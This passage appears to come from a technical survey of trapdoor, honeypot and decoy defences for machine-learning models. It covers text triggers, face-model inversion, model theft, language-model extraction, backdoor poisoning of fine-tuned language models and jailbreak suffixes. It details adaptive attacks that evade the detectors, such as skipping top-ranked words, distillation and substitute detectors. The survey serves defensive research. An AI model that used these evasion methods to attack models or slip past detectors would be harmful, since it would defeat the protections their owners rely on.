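The main tests used four datasets: two of film reviews, one of subjective and objective sentences, and one of news articles in four categories. Le and colleagues defended three kinds of classifier on each dataset: a convolutional network (CNN), a recurrent network (RNN) and BERT, a much larger pretrained language model.

A novice attacker runs the ordinary trigger search. An advanced attacker doesn't know that there are trapdoors, but ignores the 20 best-ranked words at each step in case they lead to something unusual. The strongest rival detector was SelfATK, which uses no trapdoors. Instead, the model's owner attacks the model several times and trains a network to recognise the natural triggers these attacks find. The table shows results averaged over the twelve combinations of dataset and classifier, with the lowest detection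 rate in brackets.

| Defence | Novice: detection rate | Novice: false positives | Advanced: detection rate | Advanced: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfATK | 85% (37%) | 2.2% | 67% (24%) | 3.3% |
| DARCY, 1 trapdoor per label | 95% (79%) | 2.3% | 46% (2%) | 9.9% |
| DARCY, 5 trapdoors per label | 99% (95%) | 3.1% | 90% (72%) | 4.8% |

A single trapdoor was enough against novices, but against advanced attackers it did worse than planting no trapdoors and learning from natural triggers. Adding more trapdoors overcame this weakness, whereas in image classifiers, extra trapdoors alone had barely helped against attackers who estimated the signatures.

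The paper's text gives an average false positive rate below 1% against novice attackers, but its detailed results contradict this. With five trapdoors, the rate reached 11% for the CNN on news articles. The detector also seems unstable. With one trapdoor, the RNN's false positive rate on news was 5.4% in the novice test and 80.4% in the advanced test. An attacker does not affect clean texts, so the difference probably comes from variation between training runs.

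Performance on clean texts changed little, as measured by F1, which combines how many texts of a label the classifier finds with how often it is right when it gives that label. Le and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.34%, but their detailed novice results show a drop of about 0.4 points with five trapdoors and 0.9 with one, if the score listed with the first rival detector is the original model's. The largest drop was 4.3 points, for the CNN on film reviews with one trapdoor.

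### Results against attackers who know

An adaptive attacker knows the model has trapdoors but doesn't have the detector. The attacker runs the trigger search ten times, treats the results as likely trapdoors, trains a substitute detector on them, and then searches for triggers that the substitute doesn't flag. The real detector caught almost none of these attacks when the model had one trapdoor per label, about 90% in most cases with five, and more than 98% with ten.

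Running the search more often didn't help the attacker much, because it kept finding the same few trapdoors and missing the others. This is an advantage over image trapdoors, whose signatures an attacker can estimate from ordinary attacks. However, this advantage depends on how one search algorithm behaves, and Le and colleagues say they don't know whether it holds for other models and datasets.

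An advanced adaptive attacker uses the substitute detector and also skips the best-ranked words. With five or fewer trapdoors, skipping ten words instead of one lowered the detection rate by as much as 20%. Fifteen trapdoors per label were enough to withstand this attack. When the attacker skipped up to 30 words, the CNN was the most vulnerable model and needed 30 trapdoors per label.

The oracle attacker has access to the detector and searches for triggers that evade it. Detection fell sharply against this attacker regardless of the number of trapdoors, although five trapdoors protected the CNN somewhat better than one. DARCY therefore depends on keeping the detector secret.

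The last attacker has no access to the model's weights and computes triggers on a stolen copy. The defence was weak against this attacker, even though the attacker made no effort to avoid trapdoors. On the subjectivity dataset, the triggers cut the CNN's accuracy to 0.3%, and the detector's AUC was 0.87. On the other three datasets, the AUC was between 0.59 and 0.74. The copies had apparently only partly learned the trapdoors, so some searches found natural triggers that also worked on the original model.

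### Later tests and a successor

*Bypassing DARCY Defense* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2024) retested DARCY on the same four datasets with five trapdoors per label. DARCY still caught 85% to 100% of ordinary universal triggers, but its false positive rate averaged 16%, about five times as high as in the original results for novice attacks. Detection dropped sharply against a newer trigger attack designed to evade DARCY.

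Le and colleagues designed DARCY only for universal triggers. In their tests against TextFooler and two other attacks that change each text separately, the detector did no better than guessing, with an AUC of almost exactly 0.5 in every case. An attacker who can run a separate search for each text has no reason to use a universal trigger.

The owner also cannot keep adding trapdoors, because too many can make the classifier less accurate. Peng and colleagues found that 50 trapdoors lowered the CNN's accuracy by about 35%. Le and colleagues list clean performance only for one and five trapdoors, so it is unclear how clean performance is affected by the 15 or 30 trapdoors that withstood their strongest adaptive attacks.

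Triggers that read like ordinary language are another open problem. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) showed how to generate them, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) pursues the same goal on the grounds that simple rules can spot ungrammatical triggers. DARCY's detector doesn't rely on bad grammar, but a search limited to natural phrases might never try a trapdoor such as "kilt-wearing", a possibility that Le and colleagues didn't test.

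*Snare* (2026) applies the trapdoor idea to large language models that generate text. Attackers search for strings, called jailbreak suffixes, that make such a model answer a request it should refuse. The defence, TrapSuffix, builds traps into the model so that the search either ends at a harmless suffix or produces one with a recognisable fingerprint. An attack using a fingerprinted suffix may still succeed, but the defender can trace it. *Snare* reports that the traps add no computation when the model is in use.

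## Trapdoors against model inversion, model theft and data poisoning

The attackers in the previous sections wanted a classifier to mislabel an input. Others reconstruct the private photographs a classifier was trained on (model inversion), train a copy from its outputs (model theft), or tamper with its training data (data poisoning). Researchers have built decoys against all three attacks. Some of these decoys work without a detector, which avoids the false alarms that limited the earlier defences.

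### Reconstructing faces from a model

In a model inversion attack, the attacker has a trained model and a label, and tries to recover what the training examples with that label looked like. In a face-recognition system, each label is a person, so the attacker tries to reconstruct that person's face. As in a targeted attack, the attacker searches for an image to which the model gives a high probability for the chosen label, but the image doesn't have to stay close to an original photograph.

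A high probability alone is a poor guide, because an adversarial input also gets one and need not resemble the person. Most recent attacks therefore search only among images from a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers z into a realistic face. The attacker trains it on public photographs of other people, alongside a discriminator, which learns to tell generated faces from real ones. The search then solves this problem:

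minimise loss(G(z), t) + penalty for an unnatural face, over z

G(z) is the generated face and t is the target person's label.

*Trap-MID* (Liu and Chen, 2024) protects a face recognition model with a trapdoor for every person. The attacker's generator is meant to produce a realistic image that the model classifies as the target. It can now do so by adding a faint copy of the target's trigger to a realistic picture of a stranger, which may be easier than finding the right face. The attacker ends up with a picture of the wrong person and may never find out, because running the model on a reconstruction doesn't show whether it looks like the target, whereas running it on an adversarial input does show whether the attack works.

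### Making the trigger look natural

Each trigger k covers the whole image, and the owner blends it in very weakly:

x′ = (1 − α) · x + α · k, with α = 0.02

A pixel of 100 under a trigger value of 255 becomes 103.1, compared with 115.5 for the trapdoors of Shan and colleagues. The training objective has the same two parts as theirs:

(1 − β) · loss(F(T(x)), y) + β · loss(F(T(x′)), t), with β = 0.2

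For each training image, the owner picks a target label t at random and blends in the trigger for that label. The transformation T, a random crop, flip or rotation, makes the trapdoor work on transformed images too, since an attack may transform its images during the search.

The triggers also change during training. The owner trains a separate discriminator to tell triggered images from clean ones, then adjusts the triggers to fool it while still making the classifier output their labels. Each training step updates the discriminator, the triggers and the classifier in turn.

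A theorem in the paper describes when triggered images should be the better target. The trapdoor's effectiveness, δ, is how much higher the label's average log-probability is on triggered images than on real photographs of the person. Its naturalness, ε, limits how far triggered images may depart from ordinary ones. If δ is larger than ε, triggered images match the label better on average than the real photographs do, on a measure that combines the model's output with how likely the image is.

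Suppose the model gives every real photograph an 80% probability for the right person and every triggered image 99%. Then δ = ln(0.99 / 0.80) = 0.21, so the guarantee holds only if triggered images are at most about 19% less likely than ordinary ones, on a geometric average. The paper reports no value for δ or ε. Its proof also defines ε, the measure of naturalness, by the KL divergence, a standard distance between two distributions, but then uses a different number, the average drop in log-probability from an image to its triggered version. The theorem holds if ε means this average drop.

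Liu and Chen state that the theorem doesn't guarantee that attacks will always be misled. It compares two possible end points of a search but, like the theorems for image trapdoors, doesn't establish which one the search will reach.

### Results on 1,000 people

The main tests used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The model was trained on 30,029 private photographs of 1,000 people, and the attacker had the model's weights and 30,000 photographs of other people. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier, trained on the same private photographs, assigns to the target person. The table gives averages over five training runs and includes the best result among three rival defences, which limit what the model reveals instead of planting decoys.

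| Attack | No defence | Best rival defence | Trap-MID |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | 14.3% | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| KED-MI | 56.5% | 32.5% | 9.2% |
| PLG-MI | 95.8% | 89.2% | 6.2% |
| LOMMA with GMI | 67.6% | 48.9% | 41.6% |
| LOMMA with KED-MI | 79.5% | 63.6% | 61.3% |

PLG-MI, the strongest attack on the undefended model, gives its generator a separate search region for each person. This separation may also help the generator learn each person's trigger, which would explain why PLG-MI did worse than KED-MI against the trapdoors.

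Two further measurements suggest that the trapdoors caused the drop. A detector like the one Shan and colleagues used, set to a 5% false positive rate, found the trapdoor's signature in 78.7% of PLG-MI's reconstructions. Liu and Chen also checked whether each face from PLG-MI's generator was closer to a private photograph or a public one. Private photographs were closer for 76.6% of faces when the attack targeted an undefended model, but 29.7% when it targeted a defended one. The figure was 26.5% for a generator that had never used the model, so the attack on the defended model had learned little about the private faces.

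The defence lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean test photographs from 86.2% to 81.4% and lengthened training from 15 minutes to 75. It also creates a security risk, because the model has a backdoor for each of its 1,000 people, and each trigger works more than 99% of the time. Someone who recovers a person's trigger and can upload image files could impersonate that person unless the owner also runs a detector.

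### Where Trap-MID fails

The original image trapdoors hardly protect against inversion. PLG-MI still reached 93.1% against their five small squares at a mask ratio of 0.1. The squares were faint enough for an adversarial input but probably looked unnatural to the attacker's discriminator. Whole-image triggers that stayed fixed during training did little better, at 90.9%.

The trigger's strength matters just as much. PLG-MI's accuracy was 93.9% at a blend ratio of 0.05 and 1.9% at 0.03. An owner who chose 0.05 would have working trapdoors but almost no protection. The right value also depends on the model. In a test with larger photographs, an attack called PPA reached between 56% and 74% accuracy on three modern networks defended with the default settings. Liu and Chen then gave the trapdoor more weight in training and chose the smallest blend ratio at which each network could still recognise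 triggered images. This cut attack accuracy to 15.6% on one network and below 2% on the other two.

Results vary between training runs because the triggers start from random values. KED-MI's accuracy averaged 9.2% but reached 23.8% in the worst run.

LOMMA gets past many of the trapdoors by distillation. The attacker trains student models to imitate the target's outputs on public photographs. Those photographs carry no triggers, so the students mostly don't learn the trapdoors, and a face that both the target and the students classify as the intended person has to resemble that person more closely. Combining Trap-MID with a rival defence called negative label smoothing reduced the two LOMMA results to 22.8% and 42.5%, but clean accuracy fell to 77.1%.

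Liu and Chen also designed adaptive attacks on their own defence. One attacker, who knew that trapdoors existed but not their signatures, averaged the activations of public photographs that the attack had matched to the target's label, and rewarded the generator for faces with similar activations. This raised PLG-MI's accuracy from 6.2% to 74.3%. An attacker who also had the signatures and steered away from them did no better, at 70.4%. The defended model was still harder to attack than the undefended one, on which the first attack reached 98.8%, but that attack overcame most of the protection without using the signatures.

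The attacks did worse when the attacker's public photographs came from FFHQ, a different collection of faces. The attacker without the signatures then reached 21.9%, compared with 89.4% on an undefended model, and the attacker with them reached 31.0%. Less suitable photographs make the real face harder to find, so the trapdoor becomes relatively easier to reach. How well Trap-MID works in practice therefore depends on the attacker's photographs, which the defender doesn't control.

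### Stolen copies that inherit a backdoor

In model extraction, the attacker trains a substitute model on a service's answers to thousands of queries. This gives the attacker a model that does much the same job, without the cost of labelling data.

*HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker copy the model but plants a backdoor in the copy. It assumes that the owner can't tell an attacker's queries from a customer's and can change only the service's answers. This makes planting the backdoor difficult, because the attacker's images don't contain the trigger, and the answers to them may carry no trace of a backdoor that shows only when the trigger is present. The evidence on whether copies inherit such backdoors is mixed. Shan and colleagues' substitute model did learn a trapdoor, but LOMMA's student models mostly didn't.

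HoneypotNet starts from a universal perturbation that pushes almost any image towards one label. Like other attacks, it may transfer from one copy to another. The owner replaces the last layer of the classifier with a new one, the honeypot layer, and leaves the rest alone. Training the layer takes 30 rounds of three steps:

1. **Simulate the theft.** The owner trains a small shadow model on the honeypot layer's answers to images from a set of 5,000 web pictures.
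2. **Find the trigger.** The owner adjusts a small square, 6×6 pixels for small images, until it makes the shadow model give the chosen label.
3. **Adjust the layer.** The owner trains the honeypot layer to keep the original answers on clean images and give the chosen label when the square is present.

The last step minimises this sum, where F is the original classifier, H the classifier with its new layer and δ the trigger:

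loss(H(x), F(x)) + loss(H(x + δ), t)

The next round trains the shadow model on the changed answers, so the layer and the trigger gradually adapt to what a copy would learn.

It isn't entirely clear how clean images pass the backdoor on to a copy. The layer's answers may shift slightly on clean images that share some features with the trigger. A photograph of a cat might get 5% for "truck" instead of 2%, and a copy trained on thousands of such answers would learn to associate those features with trucks. But one of the five extraction attacks used only the top label, which hides shifts this small, and the trigger still worked on 79% to 92% of images against the copies it produced. Either the shifts are sometimes large enough to change the top label, or the trigger must rely partly on weaknesses that the copies would have anyway.

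After 30,000 queries, the trigger worked on 57% to 92% of images, depending on the dataset and the attack. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 labels, the range was 74% to 86%, compared with at most 1.5% for copies of an undefended model. Copies with a different design from the original also inherited the backdoor, with success rates of 52% to 97%.

The theft still succeeds, but the owner gains a way to prove it. If a suspect model gives the chosen label to more than, say, 10% of triggered images from other classes, it is probably a copy. The copies' accuracy on clean images fell by at most 4.7 percentage points, which helps to keep the thief from noticing. Wang and colleagues also propose using the trigger to disable the copy, but that requires the owner to control the copy's inputs, and any errors would affect the thief's customers too.

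Wang and colleagues claim that HoneypotNet adds no security risk for the original model. This is doubtful, because the service runs on the honeypot layer, which has been trained to respond to the trigger. A thief who finds the trigger in the copy could use it against the original. The thief has the copy's weights and unlimited time to search. The trigger is also a small pattern for a single label, which is what the backdoor detector Neural Cleanse looks for. Wang and colleagues tested another detector and a pruning method on CIFAR-10 copies, and neither exposed or removed the backdoor. They report no test with Neural Cleanse or with a thief who knows how HoneypotNet works.

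### Useless knowledge for a language-model thief

People who copy language models often pay for each question, so they try to ask only informative ones. An attacker might pick out the terms in one answer and then ask about those the copy handles worst. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes a defence called Knowledge Trap that exploits this strategy.

The owner prepares 1,500 accurate but largely useless questions and answers, about topics such as obsolete medical theories, and links each one to three others. When a series of questions looks like an extraction attempt, the service adds a sentence mentioning one of these topics to its normal answer. If the attacker asks about it, the reply mentions more such topics. None of the links lead back to useful material, so the attacker wastes questions by following them.

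Unlike HoneypotNet, this defence has to recognise a suspicious session. It scores each question on its length, on words such as "define" and "explain", and on how long the questioning has gone on. With the paper's settings, length and wording contribute at most 0.50 to the score, so a session reaches the 0.6 threshold only after sustained questioning. An attacker can delay the trap by splitting the questions between sessions. A false alarm does little harm, however, because an honest user who triggers the trap still gets the normal answer, with an irrelevant sentence at the end.

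In medical, financial and legal tests, Knowledge Trap reduced the copy's agreement with the original by only 6.2% on average. The trap also depends on attackers choosing questions based on earlier answers, because an attacker with a fixed list of questions has no reason to follow the added topics.

### A module that absorbs poisoned examples

In data poisoning, the attacker alters some of the training examples, usually to plant a backdoor, and the victim then trains the model on the data. *Setting the Trap* (Tang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence for language models during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular task. Because the attacker has finished before training begins, the decoy has to attract the training process rather than the attacker.

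The defence relies on the lower layers of a language model mainly representing words and phrases, while the higher layers represent meaning. To test how this affects backdoors, Tang and colleagues poisoned 5% of a set of film-review sentences, using either the meaningless word "bb" or a biblical style of writing as the trigger. They then trained small classifiers on the output of each layer of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. The lowest layers were enough to recognise the poisoned sentences but not to judge whether an ordinary review was positive.

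They therefore attach a small classifier, the honeypot, to the first layer. It learns the trigger quickly and the real task badly. Its loss strengthens this tendency:

(1 − p^q) / q, with q = 0.5

This loss multiplies each example's ordinary cross-entropy gradient by p^q, where p is the probability the honeypot gives to the example's label. With q = 0.5, the gradient is multiplied by 0.9 for an example with p = 0.81 but by only 0.2 for one with p = 0.04, so training concentrates on examples whose labels the honeypot already predicts with high probability.

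The main classifier then ignores the examples that the honeypot has learned too well. For each one, the training program computes a ratio:

W = honeypot's loss on the example / main classifier's recent average loss

W is an example's honeypot loss divided by the recent average loss. If W is below 0.1, the example has no influence on the main classifier. Suppose the recent average is 0.50. A poisoned review with a honeypot loss of 0.02 has W = 0.04 and is ignored, while a clean review with a loss of 0.60 has W = 1.2 and is still used for training. After training, the owner discards the honeypot.

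On the film-review sentences, all four kinds of trigger worked every time on an undefended RoBERTa model. With the honeypot, word triggers worked 6.6% of the time, added sentences 7.7%, biblical style 20.9% and unusual syntax 22.9%. The word backdoor had practically disappeared, since 6.6% is close to the model's error rate of about 6% on clean sentences. The best earlier defences had left the style and syntax triggers working about 60% of the time. Accuracy on clean sentences fell by no more than two percentage points.

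The honeypot needs time to learn the trigger before the main classifier starts training. On these sentences, the word-trigger backdoor still worked every time after a head start of 200 steps, but only 8.6% of the time after 400. A threshold of 0.05 let the backdoor work 35% of the time, while a threshold of 0.4 lowered clean accuracy to 84%. An owner who doesn't know whether the data contain a backdoor can't measure its success rate, and so can't use that rate to tune these settings.

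Tang and colleagues also tried poisoning methods that make the trigger harder to learn, such as using fewer poisoned examples or leaving half of them with correct labels. The backdoor's success rate stayed below 25%. None of these methods used a trigger that depends on what a text means, such as praise for a particular idea in varied wording. The lower layers might not detect such a trigger, in which case the honeypot could not absorb it.

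### What each decoy has to attract

| Defence | What the decoy must attract | What the defender must recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Image trapdoors | A search for an adversarial input | Adversarial inputs among clean ones |
| Trap-MID | A search for a realistic face with a high score | Nothing |
| HoneypotNet | The training of a copy | Nothing during the theft |
| Knowledge Trap | The attacker's choice of questions | Sessions that look like extraction |
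| Fine-tuning honeypot | The training of the owner's own model | Examples that the honeypot finds too easy |

An image trapdoor needs a detector, because an attack that reaches it still makes the classifier give the wrong label. An inversion attack that reaches Trap-MID's decoy fails without one, because it recovers a stranger's face instead of the target's. The model's owner therefore has no false alarms, but also gets no warning and can't tell whether attackers have learned to avoid the trapdoors. The fine-tuning honeypot does have to pick out suspicious examples, but a false alarm loses only one training example, and no user sees it.

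Honeypot routing depends on detecting hostile requests first. The service in *HoneyRoute* (Jin, 2026) sends requests to a separate decoy model only after a filter has judged them hostile. In a small test, the filter caught 92% of 61 hostile requests.

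## How decoys change the adversarial inputs that attackers produce

A decoy can redirect an attacker's search while hardly changing the model's outputs, because a function can be small and steep at the same time. Suppose a model has a single input x, and its output for the target label is simply x. The defender adds a ripple:

f(x) = x + 0.05 · sin(100x)

The ripple changes the output by at most 0.05, but its slope, 5 · cos(100x), varies between −5 and 5. The original function has a slope of 1 everywhere, so the gradient depends mostly on the ripple.

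On the original function, an attacker who starts at x = 0 and needs an output above 0.5 could just increase x. With the ripple, the slope at 0 is 6, and a search with small steps climbs quickly to x = 0.018. It stops there, at an output of only 0.067, because the slope is zero and the function decreases on the other side. Similar peaks occur every 0.063 along x, and at 44% of starting points the gradient points away from the attacker's goal.

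The ripple also lets a defender who knows it recognise an input that someone has optimised. At the peak, sin(100x) is 0.98, and only about 6% of randomly chosen inputs give a value that high. If an image had ten pixels, each with its own ripple, the chance of all ten values being that high by accident would be about one in a trillion.

The attacker can avoid the decoy by measuring the slope over one full ripple instead of at a single point, which again gives exactly 1. Smoothing the gradient weakened the attractors for the same reason.

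*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that the gradients of a standard classifier can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. Not every such change would mislead an attacker, so a decoy has to change the differences between the labels' logits. If the defender adds the same function to every logit, each logit's gradient changes, but softmax cancels the addition and the gradient of the loss stays the same.

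### Where the gradient points

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their attractors redirect the gradient. For each of the 10,000 MNIST test images, they compared the direction to the nearest attractor with the direction in which an attacker would move to get that attractor's label. The cosine similarity was above 0.8, clearly higher than for the original classifier. In a space of 784 pixels, two random directions usually have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so 0.8 is a very strong alignment. As in the toy case, the decoder achieves this with small outputs but large gradients.

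Attacks that use only the final label have no such gradient to follow. For these attacks, Zhang and colleagues used local density, the share of nearby points with a given label. On more than half of the images, the cosine between the gradient of local density and the direction to the attractor was at least 0.1. This alignment is weak but well above chance, and a search with thousands of steps may still drift towards the attractor.

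All these measurements come from clean MNIST images, so they describe only the start of an attack. The gradient could point in a different direction later in the search, and the results might differ for colour photographs.

### A trapdoor that doesn't attract

A trapdoor's training goal covers only clean images and images with the planted pattern. Zhang and colleagues built a model that meets this goal but gives attackers no reason to approach the trapdoor. It has three parts:

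- **The classifier C** labels ordinary images and has never seen a trapdoor.
- **The trapdoor decoder W** identifies which label's trapdoor an image contains.
- **The gate D** gives the probability that an image contains any trapdoor at all.

The model's output is a weighted sum:

M(x) = D(x) · W(x) + (1 − D(x)) · C(x)

The prediction comes from the classifier on clean images, where D is close to 0, and from the decoder on images with a trapdoor, where D is close to 1. Both predictions are correct, so further training would improve little.

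Suppose an attacker wants a clean stop sign to get the label "20 km/h limit". The classifier gives that label a score of 0.02, the decoder gives it 0.50, and the gate D is 0.001, so the output is about 0.02. The decoder has a slope of 5 towards the trapdoor, and the classifier has a slope of 1 towards a natural weak region. The gate multiplies the decoder's slope by 0.001, reducing it to 0.005, but leaves the classifier's slope at almost 1, so the attacker's search moves towards the natural weak region. In a plain sum like the one that makes attractors, the decoder's slope would remain 5.

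The gate has a slope of its own, which adds a third part to the gradient:

∇M = D · ∇W + (1 − D) · ∇C + (W − C) · ∇D

Zhang and colleagues argue that an accurate gate stays close to 0 around a clean image, so the gradient there should be close to the classifier's. This doesn't quite follow, because the gate could be close to 0 and still be steep, as the ripple is. They acknowledge that the multiplication complicates the gradient, but their measurements on 10,000 MNIST images showed that the classifier's part dominated both the outputs and the gradients. They concluded that attacks would miss the trapdoor and escape detection.

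The example proves that a planted weakness need not attract attackers. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces gates like this one, and because the designers assembled the parts by hand, it gives little evidence of how often that would happen. But there is also a practical case, in which the small square trapdoors that Liu and Chen tested against model inversion hardly hindered the attack.

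### Activations that resemble the trapdoor

To test whether a trapdoor attracts attacks, Shan and colleagues compared the activations of adversarial inputs with the trapdoor's signature. In the traffic-sign model, the inputs from all six attacks were visibly more similar to the signature than clean images were. The same comparison in a model without a trapdoor showed no clear difference. Results for CIFAR-10 and the face model were similar.

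The model without a trapdoor is an imperfect control, because some of the difference between it and the trapdoored model could come from shared labels alone. In the trapdoored model, the adversarial inputs and the images used to compute the signature all get the target label, and inputs with the same label tend to have similar activations. In the model without a trapdoor, images that contain the trapdoor pattern mostly keep their own labels.

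The high detection rates with a trapdoor for every label mostly rule this out, because in that setup the detector compared genuine images of a label with that label's own signature. The attacks it caught resembled the trapdoor more than nearly all clean images did, including genuine images of the same label. High-confidence attacks probably resembled the trapdoor most, since the detector caught every CW attack at the highest confidence settings.

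### Attacks that fail before detection

Trapdoors change which adversarial input an attack produces but rarely prevent the attack from succeeding. Attractors sometimes prevent it, as the ripple did in the toy case. The table gives the share of images on which each attack changed the model's answer as the attacker intended, before any detector examined the result.

| Attack | MNIST, original | MNIST, with attractors | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, with attractors |
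|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 80.8% | 0.4% | 88.7% | 53.5% |
| PGD | 100% | 6.9% | 100% | 94.6% |
| CW | 100% | 12.9% | 100% | 100% |
| ElasticNet | 100% | 4.5% | 100% | 77.5% |
| OptMargin | 100% | 96.4% | 100% | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to a search that gets stuck in a local minimum or needs a larger change. They don't explain why this happens so much more often on MNIST. One possible reason is the step size. Each PGD step on MNIST moved a pixel by about 13 of the 255 brightness levels, while the gradient of the finest attractors reverses every 3 levels, so the gradient had often changed direction before the step ended. On CIFAR-10, a step covered only about 2.6 levels.

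Another possible reason is that adversarial inputs are much closer to the original image on CIFAR-10, so an attack that goes in a poor direction may still cross a boundary by accident. Sign-OPT needed an average L2 change of 1.38 on the undefended MNIST classifier and 0.102 on the CIFAR-10 one.

OptMargin's success on MNIST suggests that the other attacks' figures are low because their searches work poorly against the attractors, and that a better search could raise them.

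### Larger or smaller changes

If attackers had to make larger changes to avoid or overcome a decoy, their inputs would be easier to notice. Zhang and colleagues report that the average CW change on CIFAR-10 more than doubled, from 0.17 to 0.38 in L2 distance. But in that test the attacker also had to fool the analysers that detect attacks and restore labels. The Sign-OPT results separate the two effects:

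| Attack and dataset | Undefended | Attractors alone | Attractors and analysers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT, MNIST | 1.38 | 2.55 | 8.04 |
| Sign-OPT, CIFAR-10 | 0.102 | 0.0925 | 0.251 |
| CW, CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | not reported | 0.38 |
| ElasticNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | not reported | 0.45 |

With attractors alone, the attacker's change to the input nearly doubled on MNIST but became 9% smaller on CIFAR-10. A smaller change is expected because a decoy is meant to be an easy way to change the label. The large increases appeared only when the attacker also had to fool the analysers.

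Another problem with the CW and ElasticNet figures is that they are averages over successful attacks only. These attacks succeeded on every image against the undefended classifier, but on only about one in ten with the analysers in place. If those were the easiest images to attack, the increase for a typical image would be larger than the increase in the table.

By a rough calculation, the trapdoor pattern is not especially small in L2 terms, although Shan and colleagues describe trapdoors as shortcuts that are smaller than any natural weakness. A 6×6 square on a colour image covers 108 colour values, and at a mask ratio of 0.1 it changes each of them by about 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The total L2 change is roughly 0.5, about three times what CW needed on the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier in the table. An attack that ends at the trapdoor therefore probably reproduces only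 the pattern's effect on the activations.

### Do the old adversarial inputs still work?

Adding a decoy could also move a model's natural weak regions, so that adversarial inputs made for the original model would stop working. Shan and colleagues computed targeted attacks on clean versions of three of their models and tried them on the trapdoored versions. At most 3% succeeded, which the researchers took as evidence that the trapdoor had changed the model substantially.

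Targeted attacks rarely transfer between separately trained models anyway. When Zhang and colleagues computed CW attacks on a substitute CIFAR-10 model, 3.0% worked against the undefended classifier and 3.2% against the obfuscated version of their attractor model. Shan and colleagues' 3% could therefore be the normal transfer rate.

Untargeted attacks are more informative because they transfer more often. In the same test, PGD succeeded on 62.9% of images against the undefended classifier and 59.0% against the model with attractors. The attractors redirected attack searches run on their own model but left most of its natural weak regions open to attacks from another model.

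### Attacks on robust models resemble the target

An attack that ends at a decoy normally produces an image that still looks like the original to a person. If the model has been adversarially trained, however, faint speckles may not be enough to make it label a dog as a cat, and the attacker may have to add visible cat-like features.

Adjusting an image to maximise a label's score on a standard network usually produces a grainy version of the original, according to Kaur, Cohen and Lipton's *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019). Santurkar and colleagues had shown that the same procedure on adversarially trained networks produces images that strongly resemble the target class. Kaur and colleagues found the same resemblance with randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers. Gradients that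 change an image in ways a person would recognise are called perceptually aligned.

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) summarises one explanation. The data manifold is the small part of all possible pixel combinations that makes up realistic images. Some changes, such as altering the shape of an ear, keep an image on this manifold, while others, such as adding speckles, move it off. If training makes the classifier much less sensitive to changes that move images off the manifold, its gradient has to point mostly along the manifold.

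*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared models' gradients with the direction of change that makes an input more probable as a real image. Under all three training methods in the study, the similarity increased with robustness up to a point and then declined. The gradients of weakly robust and excessively robust models were not perceptually aligned.

Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly to have perceptually aligned gradients and found that they became significantly more robust. This makes it less likely that the alignment is merely a side effect of adversarial training. A decoy, by contrast, deliberately adds gradients unrelated to what the image shows.

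Recent work suggests that the resemblance is limited even in the best models. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied all the images to which a network gives a particular label with more than 90% probability. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability was high enough. They then estimated how many independent directions the samples varied in:

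dimension = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

Each variance belongs to one independent direction. If the variances are 4, 4 and 0, the dimension is (4 + 4 + 0)² / (4² + 4² + 0²) = 2. The dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, but about 10 for real photographs with one label. The network therefore assigns labels with high confidence to a very wide range of images that no person would recognise.

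Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that the set of images assigned to a label had fewer dimensions in more robust networks. But even the most robust networks accepted far more images as examples of a label than people would, and only the few labels whose sets had the fewest dimensions showed any alignment with human perception. The images they sampled started from noise and could change without limit, whereas an attacker usually makes a small change to a photograph. Still, the results suggest that a decoy can't replace every natural way to reach a label because changing an image in almost any direction can lead there.

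### Deflection

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020) used this resemblance as a defence in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*. They call an attack deflected if the resulting image looks to a person like the attacker's target class. For example, if an attack changes a picture of a 4 so much that people also read it as a 3, the classifier's answer of "3" is no longer a mistake.

The model is a capsule network, which represents each label with a group of neurons called a capsule. Each capsule's activations form a vector whose length indicates how likely the label is and whose direction describes details such as the object's position. A second network redraws the input from the predicted label's capsule and extra capsules for the background. The classifier is also trained to give the redrawn image the same label as the input.

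The defence flags an input if it fails any of these checks:

- The redrawn image must be close to the input.
- The winning capsule must produce a closer copy than any other label's capsule.
- The classifier must give the redrawn image the same label as the input.

Suppose an attacker makes a few faint changes to a 4 so that the classifier answers "3". If the "3" capsule redraws the image as a blurry 4, the classifier may label the copy "4", and the input fails the third check. To pass, the attacker needs an image that the "3" capsule can redraw accurately and whose copy the classifier also labels "3". Making the image look more like a 3 is one way to do this.

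Qin and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where its accuracy on clean images was 92.6% and 96.5% respectively. They also tried an attack designed to get past the checks as well. At each step, it changes the image to get the target label, then changes it again to satisfy the checks. On CIFAR-10, the attack got the target label less than half the time, even before detection, when it could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels, and every time when the limit was above 50.

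People then labelled images from attacks that had escaped detection. They often chose the attacker's target label, both for ordinary attacks and for the attack designed against the defence. Successful attacks on ordinary models didn't have this effect. The result supports the idea of deflection, but some undetected attacks may still look like the original image, and any that do are failures of the defence.

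Deflection also seems to depend on the original and target classes. In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the attack succeeded more often when the two classes looked alike. A small change can make some 4s look like 9s, but it is unlikely to make a ship look like a frog.

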